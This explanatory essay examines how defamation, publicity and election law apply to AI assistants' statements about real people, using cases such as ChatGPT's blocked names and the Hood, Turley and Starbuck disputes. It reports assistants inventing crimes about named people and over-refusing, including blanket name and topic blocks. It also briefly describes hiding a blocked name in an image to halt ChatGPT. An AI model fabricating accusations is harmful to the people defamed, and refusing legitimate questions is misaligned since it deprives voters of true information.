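# How AI assistants should handle real, named people: guidance from defamation, publicity and election law

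## Real people in an assistant's output, and the law that applies

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini write text on request, and many also produce images, video and speech. People ask them about other people: how a senator voted, whether a dentist ever lost her licence, or what a school-board candidate thinks about phones in class. The underlying language model writes its reply by predicting the next word from patterns in its training data, sometimes with the help of search results. When the model lacks reliable information, it may still produce a fluent but false sentence, usually called a hallucination.

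Some of these errors concern real people. ChatGPT named Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, as a guilty party in a foreign bribery scandal, when he had been the whistleblower. A clickbait website quoted Reuben Binns, who teaches computing at Oxford, as a Cambridge professor with opinions about replacing a Harry Potter actor with an AI. He did not recall speaking to the site. *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (Binns and Edwards, 2024) uses the episode as its test case and assumes, without proof, that a language model wrote the quotation. For *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023), Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley prompted popular models about the three of them and got false statements about at least two.

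Older law already applies to much of what AI assistants write about real people. Defamation law covers false statements that damage a reputation, and the right of publicity covers the use of a person's name, face or voice. In the United States, the Constitution limits both. Volokh (2024), in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, argues that AI output probably has the same free-speech protection as human writing, and that defamation remains an exception.

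Three invented people illustrate the distinctions. Senator Ruth Haldane is in her second term in the US Senate, with hundreds of recorded votes and extensive press coverage. Glenn Obermark runs a hardware store and is a candidate for his town's school board. The public record on him consists of one candidate questionnaire and two stories in the local paper. Dr Ruth Haldane is a dentist in the senator's home state who shares the senator's name but has never taken part in politics. *Defamation in the AI Era* (Quinn Emanuel, 2026) describes how Microsoft's Bing merged the biographies of Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, and Jeffrey Battle, who had pleaded guilty to seditious conspiracy, joining them with the word "however". An assistant can make the same mistake with the Haldanes by attributing accurate information about the senator to the dentist.

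### Three kinds of output

A voter asks whether Senator Haldane has ever faced a corruption inquiry, and the assistant replies that she has. The voter supplied no facts, so every claim in the reply came from the assistant. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its model to behave, calls such claims sincere assertions, meaning that the model puts them forward as true in its own voice.

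Software cannot be a defendant, so the legal question is whether the company behind it counts as the speaker. The lack of a human author does not by itself protect the company. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that defamation law has never required the defendant to have composed the words, only to have published them and, under modern American law, typically to have been at least negligent. In a 1983 Georgia case he cites, a telephone directory printed an auto repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear", and the telephone company faced liability for libel. Courts are still working out how far this reasoning applies to chatbots, but in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss an activist's suit over chatbot answers about him.

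A user who passes on an assistant's false statement about a person may be liable for defamation. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), the user owns the output, must check its accuracy before sharing it, and may not use output about a person for decisions on matters such as credit, employment or housing. Owning the output does not give the user a right to defame someone with it. In English law, as Binns and Edwards explain, anyone who repeats a libel is in principle as responsible as its original author, and Quinn Emanuel warn American users that they too may face claims. They add that a claimant may find fault easier to prove against a user than against the company, because the chat log records the prompt, the output and what the user did next. In a hypothetical case from the law firm Haynes Boone, a reporter asks an assistant about a college football player, gets a report of a drunk-driving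 arrest that was really a namesake's, and prints it without checking. The player then sues the reporter, the newspaper and the AI platform.

By contrast, if Obermark asks for a leaflet attacking his opponent's budget votes and then prints it, he is the speaker, much as a politician is the speaker of a speech that an aide wrote. Anthropic calls this kind of persuasive writing performative and does not consider it lying, because both the user and the model know that it does not express the model's own view. It also holds content a user explicitly requested to a somewhat lower standard than content the model volunteers. A legislative proposal from the James Madison Institute (2025), a Florida think tank, would go further and treat the user as the originating speaker in some circumstances, with the AI company as a mere intermediary.

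This reasoning does not cover facts that the assistant adds itself. Obermark asked for a one-sided leaflet, but he does not know that the assistant made up the claim about his opponent's unpaid taxes in the third paragraph, and he will probably believe it. An invented fact in a requested draft is therefore closer to the assistant's own answer than to Obermark's speech, and it is sensible to treat it as the assistant's answer. If anything, the assistant needs to take more care here, because a leaflet is meant to reach other people.

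In a synthetic image, video or voice recording, the person depicted appears to be the speaker. If a user orders a video of Senator Haldane announcing her resignation, the user chose the words and the company's system made the file, but the audience hears what seems to be the senator. Readers take a written falsehood as somebody's claim about her, whereas the video looks like evidence. This is the particular danger of deepfakes, which are realistic synthetic or altered media showing a real person saying or doing something they did not. Pictures can also make a false statement without words. Quinn Emanuel reports a class action, filed in January 2026, over sexualised images that xAI's chatbot Grok made from a woman's photographs. She argues that the images gave the false impression of being real photographs of her.

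The user's main duty before passing on text is to check it. Checking does not help with a cloned voice, because the user already knows that the person never said the words. The main question is whether that person, who is outside the conversation, has consented. OpenAI's *Service Terms*, for instance, forbid customers of its voice-generation tool to reproduce anyone's voice without that person's express consent, and require them to disclose that AI generated the speech.

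### The elements of a defamation claim

Defamation is a false statement of fact about an identifiable person, communicated to someone else, that harms that person's reputation. Written defamation is called libel, and spoken defamation is called slander. A claimant in the United States must prove every element of the claim. *Defamation*, a guide from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, reproduces the standard list of four elements from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law: a false and defamatory statement about another person, an unprivileged publication to a third party, fault, and harm. The first element combines several requirements, which the list below separates.

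1. There is a statement of fact, which a reasonable reader would take as a claim that evidence could prove or disprove. "Senator Haldane took $40,000 from a road contractor" is one, and "Senator Haldane is a coward" is not.
2. The statement is false. If Obermark really has a drunk-driving conviction, an answer that reports it may cost him the election without defaming him.
3. It concerns an identifiable person. "Dr Ruth Haldane overbills her patients" meets this test, while "plenty of dentists overbill" points at nobody.
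4. It is defamatory, meaning that it tends to lower the person in the community's estimation or to deter others from dealing with them. A wrong graduation year for Dr Haldane is merely an error, but an invented malpractice finding would drive patients away.
5. Someone publishes it, without a privilege such as the one that protects testimony in court. If Dr Haldane asks an assistant about herself and reads the answer alone, there is no publication; if one patient asks and reads the same answer, there is.
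6. The publisher is at fault. A company that keeps serving the malpractice story after Dr Haldane has sent it proof of the mix-up has probably failed to take reasonable care.
7. The statement causes harm, or is of a kind that the law treats as harmful without proof of a loss. Forty patients read the story and cancel their appointments.

The fifth element, publication, is met when a statement is communicated to even one person other than its subject. *What "Publication" Means in Defamation Cases*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, answers the objection that a chatbot's replies are private exchanges that differ from user to user. Defamation law has always covered personal letters and telephone calls.

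How much fault a claimant must prove depends on who they are. According to the Digital Media Law Project, an online legal guide, a private figure must prove negligence, a failure to take reasonable care, while a public official or public figure must prove actual malice. Actual malice means knowing that the statement was false or recklessly disregarding whether it was. Dr Haldane is plainly a private figure and the senator a public official, but Obermark is harder to classify.

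Most disputes over AI answers will be about the last two elements. When an assistant attributes the senator's ethics inquiry to the dentist and a patient reads it, nobody will seriously dispute that the statement is false, that it names her or that it is damaging. Quinn Emanuel regards fault as the largest obstacle for claimants, since the company did not know what its model would produce.

### When nothing false is said

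FindLaw's *Right of Publicity* defines that right as a person's right to control and profit from the commercial use of their name, likeness and persona. A claimant must show that someone used a protected attribute without consent for a commercial or otherwise exploitative purpose. The Digital Media Law Project notes that news reporting and other expressive uses normally fall outside the right if they reasonably relate to a matter of legitimate public interest. These rules come from state law and vary by state.

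Defamation requires a false statement, but the right of publicity protects people against unauthorised use of their identity even when everything said about them is true. If a toothpaste company has an assistant generate an advertisement with Dr Haldane's face, her real name and the accurate caption "dentist since 2009", she has no defamation claim over the caption, but the company has used her identity to sell toothpaste without her permission. The bribery story about the senator is the reverse case, because the news answer can properly use her name but defames her. A cloned voice in which the senator endorses the toothpaste could raise both claims if the false endorsement also damages her reputation.

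Many American states also recognise false light, a privacy claim that covers offensive false impressions that reach the public at large. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Other Torts (Besides Libel) and Liability for AI Companies* suggests treating it much like defamation in AI cases. Data protection law, which Binns and Edwards say exists in Europe and more than 120 other jurisdictions, gives living people rights over information about them, including rights to have inaccurate data corrected or erased.

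### Why the law is only a guide

A legal duty is one that a court will enforce, for example by awarding damages or ordering someone to stop. A good norm is a rule that an assistant ought to follow whether or not anyone could sue. Defamation law is a good source of norms because judges have spent centuries distinguishing harmful falsehood from fair comment. But courts use it to decide whether someone is legally liable, which is a different question from what an assistant ought to say about a person.

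The law mostly provides remedies after the harm is done. The usual remedy is money, and in some states, according to the Digital Media Law Project, a claimant must ask for a correction before they can recover certain kinds of damages. Binns and Edwards point out that someone in Binns's position probably cares less about a small award than about what strangers will read the next time they ask. An assistant has to decide what to say before anyone has complained or been hurt.

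The fault requirement leaves a second gap. If a careful company's model produces the malpractice story anyway, Dr Haldane may have no claim, even though her patients have read the same words. The gap is wider for the senator, who has to prove actual malice. That rule exists so that people aren't frightened out of criticising the powerful, which is no reason to let an assistant make up bribes. The norm for assistants should be stricter than the law, and they should not invent accusations about anyone, however famous. A company can't satisfy this norm through its terms of use, because those bind the user who accepted them, and Dr Haldane did not.

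Defamation law varies by country. In England, a libel claimant need not prove fault, although since 2013 the claimant has had to show serious harm. American law requires proof of at least negligence. Courts also disagree about whether a company is the publisher of what its automated system produces. An English judge held in 2009 that Google was not the publisher of its automated search snippets, but an Australian court later rejected that reasoning because search engines "operate precisely as intended by those who own them". If a company applied the strictest rule everywhere, the most restrictive country's law would limit what its assistant could tell voters in other countries about their candidates.

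Scale also changes the problem. The subject of a newspaper story can read and challenge it, but an assistant gives thousands of private answers in varying words. If 50,000 people ask about Senator Haldane during a campaign and one answer in 200 contains the same invented charge, 250 people read it, and she may never see it. It follows that the model's decisions are, as Anthropic describes them, "more like policies than individual choices", and Anthropic suggests imagining the same message arriving from 1,000 different users. A court examines one statement to one reader, but whoever writes an assistant's rules has to consider all its answers, including the good ones that a rule would stop.

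That last point is why a norm should sometimes be looser than an overly cautious reading of the law. A company that thinks only about lawsuits will be tempted to have its assistant avoid any allegation against a named person, true or not. Anthropic rejects the idea that an unhelpful response is "an automatically safe choice". An assistant that declined every question about anyone called Ruth Haldane would avoid confusing the dentist with the senator, but it also wouldn't tell the senator's constituents how she votes.

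## Blocking a name altogether

A company could use a name block to stop its assistant from confusing the two Ruth Haldanes. It would add the name to a list, which takes a few minutes, and a filter would then end any reply containing that name. OpenAI used a name block in ChatGPT from 2023 until at least the spring of 2025, and users worked out some of the names on it, so there is decent evidence of what a block does in practice.

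### How the ChatGPT filter worked

The filter was a program separate from the language model. The model wrote its reply as usual while the filter compared the text with the list and cut the reply off if it found a match. The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024) reports that when users asked who David Mayer was, ChatGPT began to answer, then deleted everything it had written and displayed "I'm unable to produce a response."

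404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reports that a listed name anywhere in a prompt ended the chat, even midway through a conversation and even if the question was not about that person. A request to read "reyam divad" from right to left also ended the chat, presumably because the filter detected the name in the model's reply.

A filter like this compares characters, so it cannot tell which David Mayer a user means or whether the sentence accuses him of anything. The model has no access to the filter either. After OpenAI lifted the block on Mayer, reporters asked ChatGPT why it had been unable to say his name, and according to Deccan Herald's *Why wouldn’t ChatGPT say this dead professor’s name?* it answered that it wasn't sure.

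Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) found that the block affected ChatGPT but not OpenAI's API, which developers use to build the company's models into their own software. An outside developer's chatbot could therefore discuss people whom ChatGPT could not mention.

### The names on the list

In late November 2024, users noticed that the name David Mayer caused ChatGPT to fail. Within days they found five more names that did the same: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

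The first person whose name was blocked in ChatGPT was probably Hood, the Australian mayor it had described as a criminal in a bribery scandal he exposed. He was chief financial officer of Note Printing Australia, a subsidiary of the country's central bank, when he discovered that the company was bribing foreign officials. He told The Courier, a newspaper in Victoria, that ChatGPT's answers mixed some entirely correct paragraphs with false claims that he had been found guilty and jailed for 30 months. His lawyers sent OpenAI a concerns notice, the letter that opens a defamation claim in Australia. Ars Technica first encountered the block on his name in mid-2023, while reporting on his complaint.

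Turley, a law professor at George Washington University, complained in an April 2023 column that ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment claim against him. Turley (2024) writes in *Ghosted by ChatGPT* that the chatbot placed the incident on a 2018 trip to Alaska that never took place, while he was on the faculty of Georgetown Law, where he has never taught. It cited a Washington Post article that did not exist. He did not sue, and he says OpenAI never contacted him, but ChatGPT stopped producing responses that contained his name.

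The reasons for the other entries are less certain. Scorza, an Italian data-protection lawyer, had explained online how to use European privacy law to have ChatGPT's data on him deleted, and Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* infers that OpenAI met his request by listing his name. Nobody has found a reason for Faber, a CNBC anchor. Zittrain, a Harvard professor who writes about internet governance, said he had not asked to be excluded. The New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI cites work by both him and Turley, but 404 Media got normal answers when it tried the names of other writers cited there.

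Mayer is the oddest case, since many people have that name. One, a theatre historian in Manchester who died in 2023, had trouble with banks and airlines for years because a Chechen rebel on a terror watch list had used his name as an alias. People speculating online thought the block more likely concerned David Mayer de Rothschild, of the banking family. He told the Guardian he had made no request, and ChatGPT answered questions about "David de Rothschild" without difficulty.

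OpenAI first said that ChatGPT might withhold some information about people to protect their privacy. It then said that one of its tools had flagged Mayer's name by mistake, and it removed that entry by December 3, 2024. It did not explain the other blocked names. A history of complaints explains the blocks on Hood, Turley and probably Scorza, but it can't be the whole rule, because Mark Walters, a radio host who had sued OpenAI for defamation, was not on the list when Ars Technica tested his name.

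### How Hood's complaint ended

Published accounts disagree about how the dispute ended. Ars Technica says it ended in April 2023, when OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements within the 28 days that Hood had allowed. Panichi (2024), in *OpenAI settles with Australian whistleblower in first chatbot defamation case*, reported a quiet settlement in February 2024 and cited Hood's lawyer, who confirmed that OpenAI had agreed to remove the false content. Hood says he dropped the case, chiefly because a trial would have cost tens of thousands of dollars. Wilding (2024), a media-law researcher in Sydney, adds that it was also difficult to fight a company based in the United States and to prove that enough people had read the claim.

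The April 2023 date is the hardest to accept. Hood recalls that OpenAI ignored his lawyers' letter at first and replied only after several follow-ups, in an aggressive tone, pointing to a disclaimer on its website. A settlement within 28 days therefore seems unlikely. The later accounts fit together reasonably well. OpenAI changed what ChatGPT produced, which reduced the damages Hood could hope for, and he gave up a claim he could not afford to pursue. His lawyer could fairly call that a settlement. Some reports mention a lawsuit, but Hood seems never to have gone beyond the preliminary notice, and no court ruled on the complaint.

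### Whether such blocks remain

MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative advocacy group, asked ChatGPT about Turley in April 2025 and got the error message every time. At about the same time, the cartoonist Ted Rall reported that his own name produced the same error. In *ChatGPT Is Disappearing Its Enemies*, he attributes the block to a 2023 article in which he wrote that ChatGPT had libelled him. It is unclear whether the list is still in use in late 2026.

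OpenAI now has a formal route for complaints. Under its *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, a person can ask the company to keep information about them out of replies. They must prove their identity, link to the chats concerned and give reasons. Reviewers then weigh the request against freedom of expression and the public interest, and information tied to someone's public role is more likely to stay. This is a clear improvement on a secret list, but the procedure treats a name as one kind of data a person may ask to have removed, alongside an email address or phone number. OpenAI does not explain how it carries out an approved request, though it could do so with a name filter.

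### The case for a block

A block is cheap and quick because engineers don't have to retrain the model or find out why it produced the false claim. Techdirt, which dislikes the practice, calls it possibly the least costly way for AI companies to avoid nuisance legal threats. Speed also matters to the person concerned. If an assistant is telling Dr Haldane's patients about an invented malpractice finding, she would probably rather have it stop answering questions about her today than wait until next month for it to answer them correctly.

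For some time, OpenAI also had few alternatives to blocking a name. Fortune (2024) reports that Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, asked the company to stop ChatGPT from giving a false date of birth for him and learned that this was impossible. According to the complaint that his organisation, noyb, then filed, OpenAI said it could filter prompts containing his name, but only by blocking everything about him. In 2026, OpenAI still promises in its *Europe privacy policy* to consider a correction only as far as the law and "the technical capabilities of our models" allow.

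A block is also less certain than its supporters might suggest. A filter reliably stops a string of characters in one product, but the false claim can still reach readers by other routes. Microsoft's Bing repeated the harassment story about Turley, which OpenAI's list could not have prevented. The filter also did not apply to OpenAI's API. Even in the filtered product, users could ask about a person without naming them. Rall says that questions about who had won one of his prizes or written one of his books produced either a refusal or a false answer.

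Meta had a similar problem with Robby Starbuck, the activist who later sued Google as well. Its chatbot claimed that he had taken part in the riot at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. *Robby Starbuck files defamation lawsuit against Meta* (Parvini, 2025) reports his lawsuit's allegation that Meta let the claims run for months after he complained, then removed his name from the chatbot's written answers. Starbuck said his name still appeared in news stories the product displayed, so users could start from there and ask for more. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, apologised and admitted that the fix "didn't address the underlying problem". The two sides later settled, according to Fox Business' *Robby Starbuck, Meta settle lawsuit over AI chatbot defamation claim*.

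### What a block costs other people

Suppose that 2,000 people share a name, and one of them complains about a false claim. Users ask about the complainant 100 times a month, and 10 of the answers repeat the claim. They ask about each of the other 1,999 people an average of five times a month. Adding the name to the list would stop 10,095 answers a month to prevent 10 false ones, and 9,995 of those would be about people who never complained. The figures are invented, but the ratio of blocked answers to false ones will be high for any common name. Reuben Binns, the Oxford academic with the misattributed quotation, similarly told the Wall Street Journal that there are lots of David Mayers and that data protection needs some way of telling them apart.

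Blocking a name also stops the assistant from doing tasks that only mention a namesake. Ars Technica points out that a teacher with a David Mayer in the class could not have used ChatGPT to sort the class list. A blocked name can also appear in material that the user has not read closely. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer, hid "David Mayer" in faint type in a picture of an equation, and ChatGPT stopped when it processed the picture, with no explanation the user could have understood. A website owner could use the same trick to keep an assistant from reading a page. A politician's office could, in principle, put a blocked name in the footer of every press release and keep the assistant from reading any of them.

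The loss is greatest when the person holds office. Hood was an elected mayor, and while the block lasted, a resident of Hepburn Shire could not use ChatGPT to find out how he had voted on the budget or to summarise council minutes that mentioned him. In the earlier example, where 250 of 50,000 answers about Senator Haldane contain an invented charge, a block would also remove the other 49,750. Some of those will contain other mistakes, but most would have told a voter something true about a candidate.

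### What a threat can buy

None of the six names belongs to a politician known to have set out to silence an assistant. Hood wanted a correction, and Turley objected to the block at least as strongly as to the original falsehood. Still, the incentive to block names is dangerous. Suppose the Senate's ethics committee did investigate Senator Haldane, and her lawyers write to an AI company calling the story false. Checking it would take a day or two and a lawsuit could cost a great deal, while adding her name to the block list takes a minute. A company that considers only its own time and money will add the name whether or not the story is true. Obermark, the school-board candidate, is unlikely to have lawyers who write such letters, and even Hood, who had lawyers and a strong case, could not afford a trial.

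The law does little to correct this. A person whom an assistant defames may have a legal claim, but voters who get no answer about a senator generally do not. Turley asks whether people should have a positive right to be known, but concedes that no American precedent establishes one. A good norm therefore has to require more of companies than the law does. Before blocking anything, they should ask for evidence that the disputed statement is false, not just a lawyer's letter saying so.

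Blocking names secretly makes matters worse, because outsiders cannot tell whether the company is being cautious or retaliating. Rall believes OpenAI is erasing its enemies. MRC Free Speech America suspects political bias, because ChatGPT would talk at length about Nina Jankowicz, a former Biden official with whom Turley has long argued. Turley doubts that anyone was retaliating, and he is probably right, since the list also included Zittrain, Faber and a dead theatre historian. OpenAI could have ended the speculation by telling users that it had blocked the names and why.

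### Refusing whole subjects

Companies also block whole topics or types of output. During the 2024 elections, Google had its Gemini assistant decline questions about elections and political figures and send users to Google Search. In March 2025, TechCrunch found that Gemini still declined many of these questions and did not reliably name the sitting president. An advantage over a list of blocked names is that no candidate can get special treatment by threatening to sue. Referring users to a search engine is also more useful than showing an error message. But a topic-wide block withholds even uncontroversial facts, and it hurts little-known candidates most. A voter can read about Senator Haldane almost anywhere but would have trouble finding the questionnaire Obermark filled in without help.

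A model can also avoid criticising powerful people without a list of blocked names or a rule against it. WGAU's *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports on a study in which major models were likely to refuse to criticise restrictive leaders around the world. If that tendency comes from training, removing the filters will not fix it, and developers will find it only by testing for over-refusal.

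In late October 2025 Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wrote to Google's chief executive about Gemma, the company's family of small models for developers. When asked whether anyone had accused her of rape, Gemma had produced a story about a state trooper and a 1987 election campaign, with links to dead or unrelated pages. Blackburn said that there had been no such accusation, that the campaign had taken place in 1998, and that the answer was defamation rather than a harmless hallucination. Within days Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, but kept it available through the API. Google said it had never meant Gemma to answer consumers' factual questions.

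Google responded to Blackburn much faster than OpenAI responded to Hood, surely in part because of a senator's influence. Still, removing Gemma from a public chat window was a better remedy than blocking Blackburn's name would have been. A small model with no search tool is a poor source of facts about anyone, so the removal also protected people who had never heard of Gemma, and Google's other products could still answer questions about Blackburn. The fix was incomplete because developers could still get the same story from the model.

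### Images of politicians

The argument for blocking is stronger for pictures, because viewers may take a realistic image as evidence. In March 2024 the image service Midjourney began refusing requests for pictures of Joe Biden and Donald Trump. OpenAI's DALL·E models also refused to depict public figures. OpenAI counted more than 250,000 requests that ChatGPT turned down for images of Trump, Biden, Kamala Harris and their running mates in the month before the 2024 election. Many of those requests must have been for jokes. Blocking a senator's name stops an obvious cartoon of her riding a snail as well as a fake photograph of her taking cash.

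When OpenAI released a new image generator with GPT-4o in March 2025, it stopped blocking adult public figures by default. It kept its rules against sexual, violent and hateful images, and let people opt out of being depicted. The company cited educational, historical, satirical and political uses. Joanne Jang, who then led its work on model behaviour, added that OpenAI did not want to decide who was important enough to deserve protection. The usage policies it issued in October 2025 prohibit using another person's likeness without consent in ways that could confuse viewers about what is authentic. OpenAI's Sora video app, launched in September 2025, was stricter and required living people to opt in.

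The new default for images is an improvement, but the opt-out is still a name block, now requested by the subject. That suits Dr Haldane if she knows it exists, but it effectively lets the senator veto political cartoons. A better rule would honour a politician's opt-out for realistic images, which can deceive, and ignore it for drawings that nobody could mistake for a photograph. For a private person's face or voice, asking for consent beforehand is safer than waiting for an objection.

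### When a temporary block is defensible

A short block makes sense when an assistant keeps producing a serious falsehood about someone, the company has good evidence that it is false, and engineers have no narrower fix ready. Suppose that on Monday Dr Haldane sends the company a letter from the state dental board confirming her clean record. The company runs 60 test questions, and 20 of the answers repeat the malpractice story. It needs until Friday to add a claim-level correction, which would stop that one falsehood without affecting other answers.

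Until then it can block replies that contain both "Ruth Haldane" and a word such as "malpractice" or "dentist", which leaves the senator's voting record available. The company should apply the filter to the API as well, since Dr Haldane's patients may be using another firm's app. Users should see a message instead of an error, saying that the company has paused answers on this subject because earlier ones were wrong, with a link to the board's public register. The block should lapse on Friday unless a named employee renews it and records the reason.

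The same design needs more care with the senator. A filter on her name together with "bribery" would block an invented charge, but also news of a real indictment, which voters would want to know about. For an official, the company should never block the name outright. It should limit a filter like this one to a day or two and show links to current news reports instead of the model's own summary.

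Blocking a name is easier to justify in an old model that the company is about to retire. Hood says that OpenAI corrected the newer version of ChatGPT and made the older one return an error when asked about his past. That was a reasonable stopgap, because users could get the right answer from the newer model. But nobody ended it. Wilding reported in February 2024 that ChatGPT's newer version no longer produced the bribery claim, yet that December ChatGPT was still ending chats over Hood's name.

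## Deciding whether someone is a public or a private figure

An assistant that doesn't block people's names needs another rule for what it may say about them, and a common starting point is to ask whether the person is a public figure. OpenAI's reviewers already do something like this when people ask the company to remove information about them from ChatGPT. The term "public figure" comes from American defamation law, where the Supreme Court worked out the categories in three decisions between 1964 and 1974, for reasons that only partly apply to an assistant.

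### The advertisement in *Sullivan*

On March 29, 1960, the New York Times carried a full-page advertisement, "Heed Their Rising Voices", to raise money for the civil rights movement and Martin Luther King Jr.'s legal defence. Two of its ten paragraphs contained mistakes, which the U.S. Supreme Court listed in *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964). Students protesting at the Alabama State Capitol had sung the national anthem, not "My Country, 'Tis of Thee". The state had expelled nine students for demanding service at a lunch counter, not for leading that protest. Police had gone to the campus in large numbers but had not ringed it, and nobody had padlocked the dining hall to starve the students. King had been arrested four times, not seven.

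L. B. Sullivan, the elected commissioner who supervised the police in Montgomery, Alabama, sued for libel. The advertisement did not mention him, but he argued that readers would take its accusations against the police as accusations against him. The trial judge told the jury to presume that the statements were false, malicious and harmful to him. The jury awarded him $500,000, although only about 35 copies of that day's paper had gone to Montgomery County.

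The Supreme Court reversed, reasoning that some errors are inevitable in free debate. Critics who must prove every detail in court may keep quiet even about things that are true, because proof is expensive and may fail. The Court therefore held that a public official cannot recover damages for a false statement about official conduct without proving actual malice, meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Ill will is irrelevant, so someone who loathes a senator but honestly believes a false story about her does not have actual malice.

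Courts later held that a speaker is reckless only if they seriously doubted the story or knew it was probably false. Failing to check is not enough by itself, though a speaker can't deliberately avoid the truth and then claim not to have known it. The official must also prove all this with "convincing clarity", a higher standard than the usual civil one of more likely than not.

Sullivan's evidence fell well short of proving actual malice. Nobody at the Times checked the advertisement against stories in the paper's own files that contradicted it, but the staff had trusted the good reputations of the people who signed it. The justices called that negligence at most. They also held that criticism of a police force is not automatically an accusation against the official in charge of it. Likewise, when a user complains about a department and asks who runs it, an assistant should not automatically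 treat the complaint as an accusation against that person.

### From officials to public figures

Wally Butts was athletic director at the University of Georgia, but a private association employed him, so he was not a public official. The Saturday Evening Post accused him of giving Georgia's plays to the University of Alabama's coach before a 1962 game. Its source was an insurance salesman on probation over bad cheques, who had overheard a phone call because of a fault on the line. Nobody at the magazine looked at the man's notes, interviewed the other supposed witness or watched the film of the game. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld Butts's award of $460,000 in *Curtis Publishing Co. v. Butts* (1967).

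The same ruling threw out an award to Edwin Walker, a former general. The Associated Press had reported that he led a charge against federal marshals during a riot over a Black student's admission to the University of Mississippi. Its correspondent was at the scene, appeared trustworthy and had to file quickly. An assistant answering a question about a ten-year-old allegation has no such deadline, so its position is closer to the magazine's.

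Seven justices agreed that both men were public figures, Butts because of his position and Walker because he had thrust himself into the "vortex" of a controversy. They disagreed about what public figures must prove to win a libel suit. Justice Harlan, writing for four justices, would have required them to show that the publisher had departed severely from responsible reporting. Chief Justice Warren wanted both officials and public figures to have to prove actual malice, because private institutions now made many decisions that governments once made. Five justices supported his standard, and it became the law.

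Seven years later the justices decided where to stop. Elmer Gertz, a Chicago lawyer, represented the family of a youth whom a policeman had shot dead. The John Birch Society's magazine called him a "Leninist" and a "Communist-fronter" and implied that he had a criminal record, which he did not. The editor checked none of it. Gertz was well known among lawyers and had served on city committees, but he had never discussed the policeman with the press, and the U.S. Supreme Court's *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc* (1974) held that he was a private figure. Courts still use the categories in that opinion:

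- Public officials hold government office. A 1971 decision applied the same rule to candidates.
- All-purpose public figures have so much fame or influence that they count as public in every context.
- Limited-purpose public figures have pushed themselves to the front of a particular controversy in order to affect how it turns out, and they count as public only for that controversy.
- Private figures are everyone else. States may set their own standard of fault for them, provided that they require some. In a Texas case published by FindLaw, the test is whether the publisher knew or should have known that the statement was false.

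A private figure who proves only negligence can recover damages for actual injury, which includes humiliation and harm to reputation as well as lost money. In Gertz v. Robert Welch, the Supreme Court also accepted that someone could become a public figure involuntarily, but expected such cases to be "exceedingly rare". A Georgia judge ruled that Mark Walters, the radio host who sued OpenAI, was a public figure.

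*Gertz* gives two reasons for treating public officials and public figures differently from private people. They usually have better access to the media, so they can contradict a false story themselves. They have also accepted closer scrutiny by seeking office or attention, which the Court considered the more important reason. The Court rejected a test that would have required plaintiffs to prove actual malice for any report on a matter of public interest, whoever it concerned, because it did not want judges deciding which subjects deserved protection.

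### How a governor's claim survived

The actual-malice rule makes it hard for politicians to win defamation cases, but they can still sue. On June 10, 2025, a reporter asked President Trump when he had last spoken to Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, and Trump replied, "A day ago." They had in fact spoken for 16 minutes late on June 6, California time. Newsom answered on X, "There was no call. Not even a voicemail." That evening the Fox News host Jesse Watters played Trump's remarks without the words "a day ago", cited a log of the earlier call and asked why Newsom would lie. The caption below him read "Gavin Lied About Trump's Call".

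In *Gavin C. Newsom v. Fox News Network, LLC*, Judge Sean Lugg (2026) refused to dismiss the suit Newsom had filed in Delaware, where Fox has its corporate home. As a public official, Newsom has to show actual malice. But at this stage a Delaware judge assumes that Newsom's factual allegations are true and asks only whether Newsom could conceivably win. Newsom may rely on circumstantial evidence, and Lugg lists seven kinds, including an obvious reason to doubt a source, a financial motive, a preconceived story and a refusal to retract. Newsom pointed to the edited clip and to what he called a pattern of false narratives about him. Watters had apologised on air in July, saying that Newsom "wasn't lying" but had been "confusing and unclear". Lugg left a jury to decide whether that was a full retraction.

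Lugg has not found that Fox defamed Newsom, who will need much stronger evidence at trial. Even so, the case is a useful warning for assistants, which could easily make the same cut. Asked for a two-sentence summary of the press conference, an assistant might drop "a day ago" as a minor detail. That would turn a dispute about when the two men last spoke into one about whether they ever had, and make the governor look like a liar. The actual-malice test would not catch this error, because the assistant would have no motive to mislead and would not doubt its summary. A better rule is for an assistant to check exactly what someone was denying before it says they lied.

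### The campaign to overturn *Sullivan*

Alan Dershowitz, a retired Harvard law professor who defended Trump at his 2020 impeachment trial, sued CNN over another edited clip. He complained that CNN had aired only part of one of his answers and made him look as if he had lost his mind. According to the ABA Journal, the appeals court ruled against him because the evidence suggested that CNN's reporters sincerely believed what they said, even if they were mistaken. He then asked the Supreme Court to abandon the actual malice rule, at least for public figures who are private citizens.

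The Court declined on June 29, 2026, in an order that Fortune (2026) describes as brief and unexplained. Justice Clarence Thomas (2026) dissented in *Alan M. Dershowitz v. Cable News Network, Inc*, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch. Thomas wrote that Dershowitz had "predictably" lost under a standard the Court itself had created. In a passage that Law&Crime quotes, he said the standard for public figures has no basis in the Constitution's text, history or structure. Gorsuch had argued on more practical grounds in a 2021 dissent that the rule rewards publishers who don't investigate, because a publisher that knows nothing has no doubts. He also wrote that social media can turn a private citizen into a public figure overnight.

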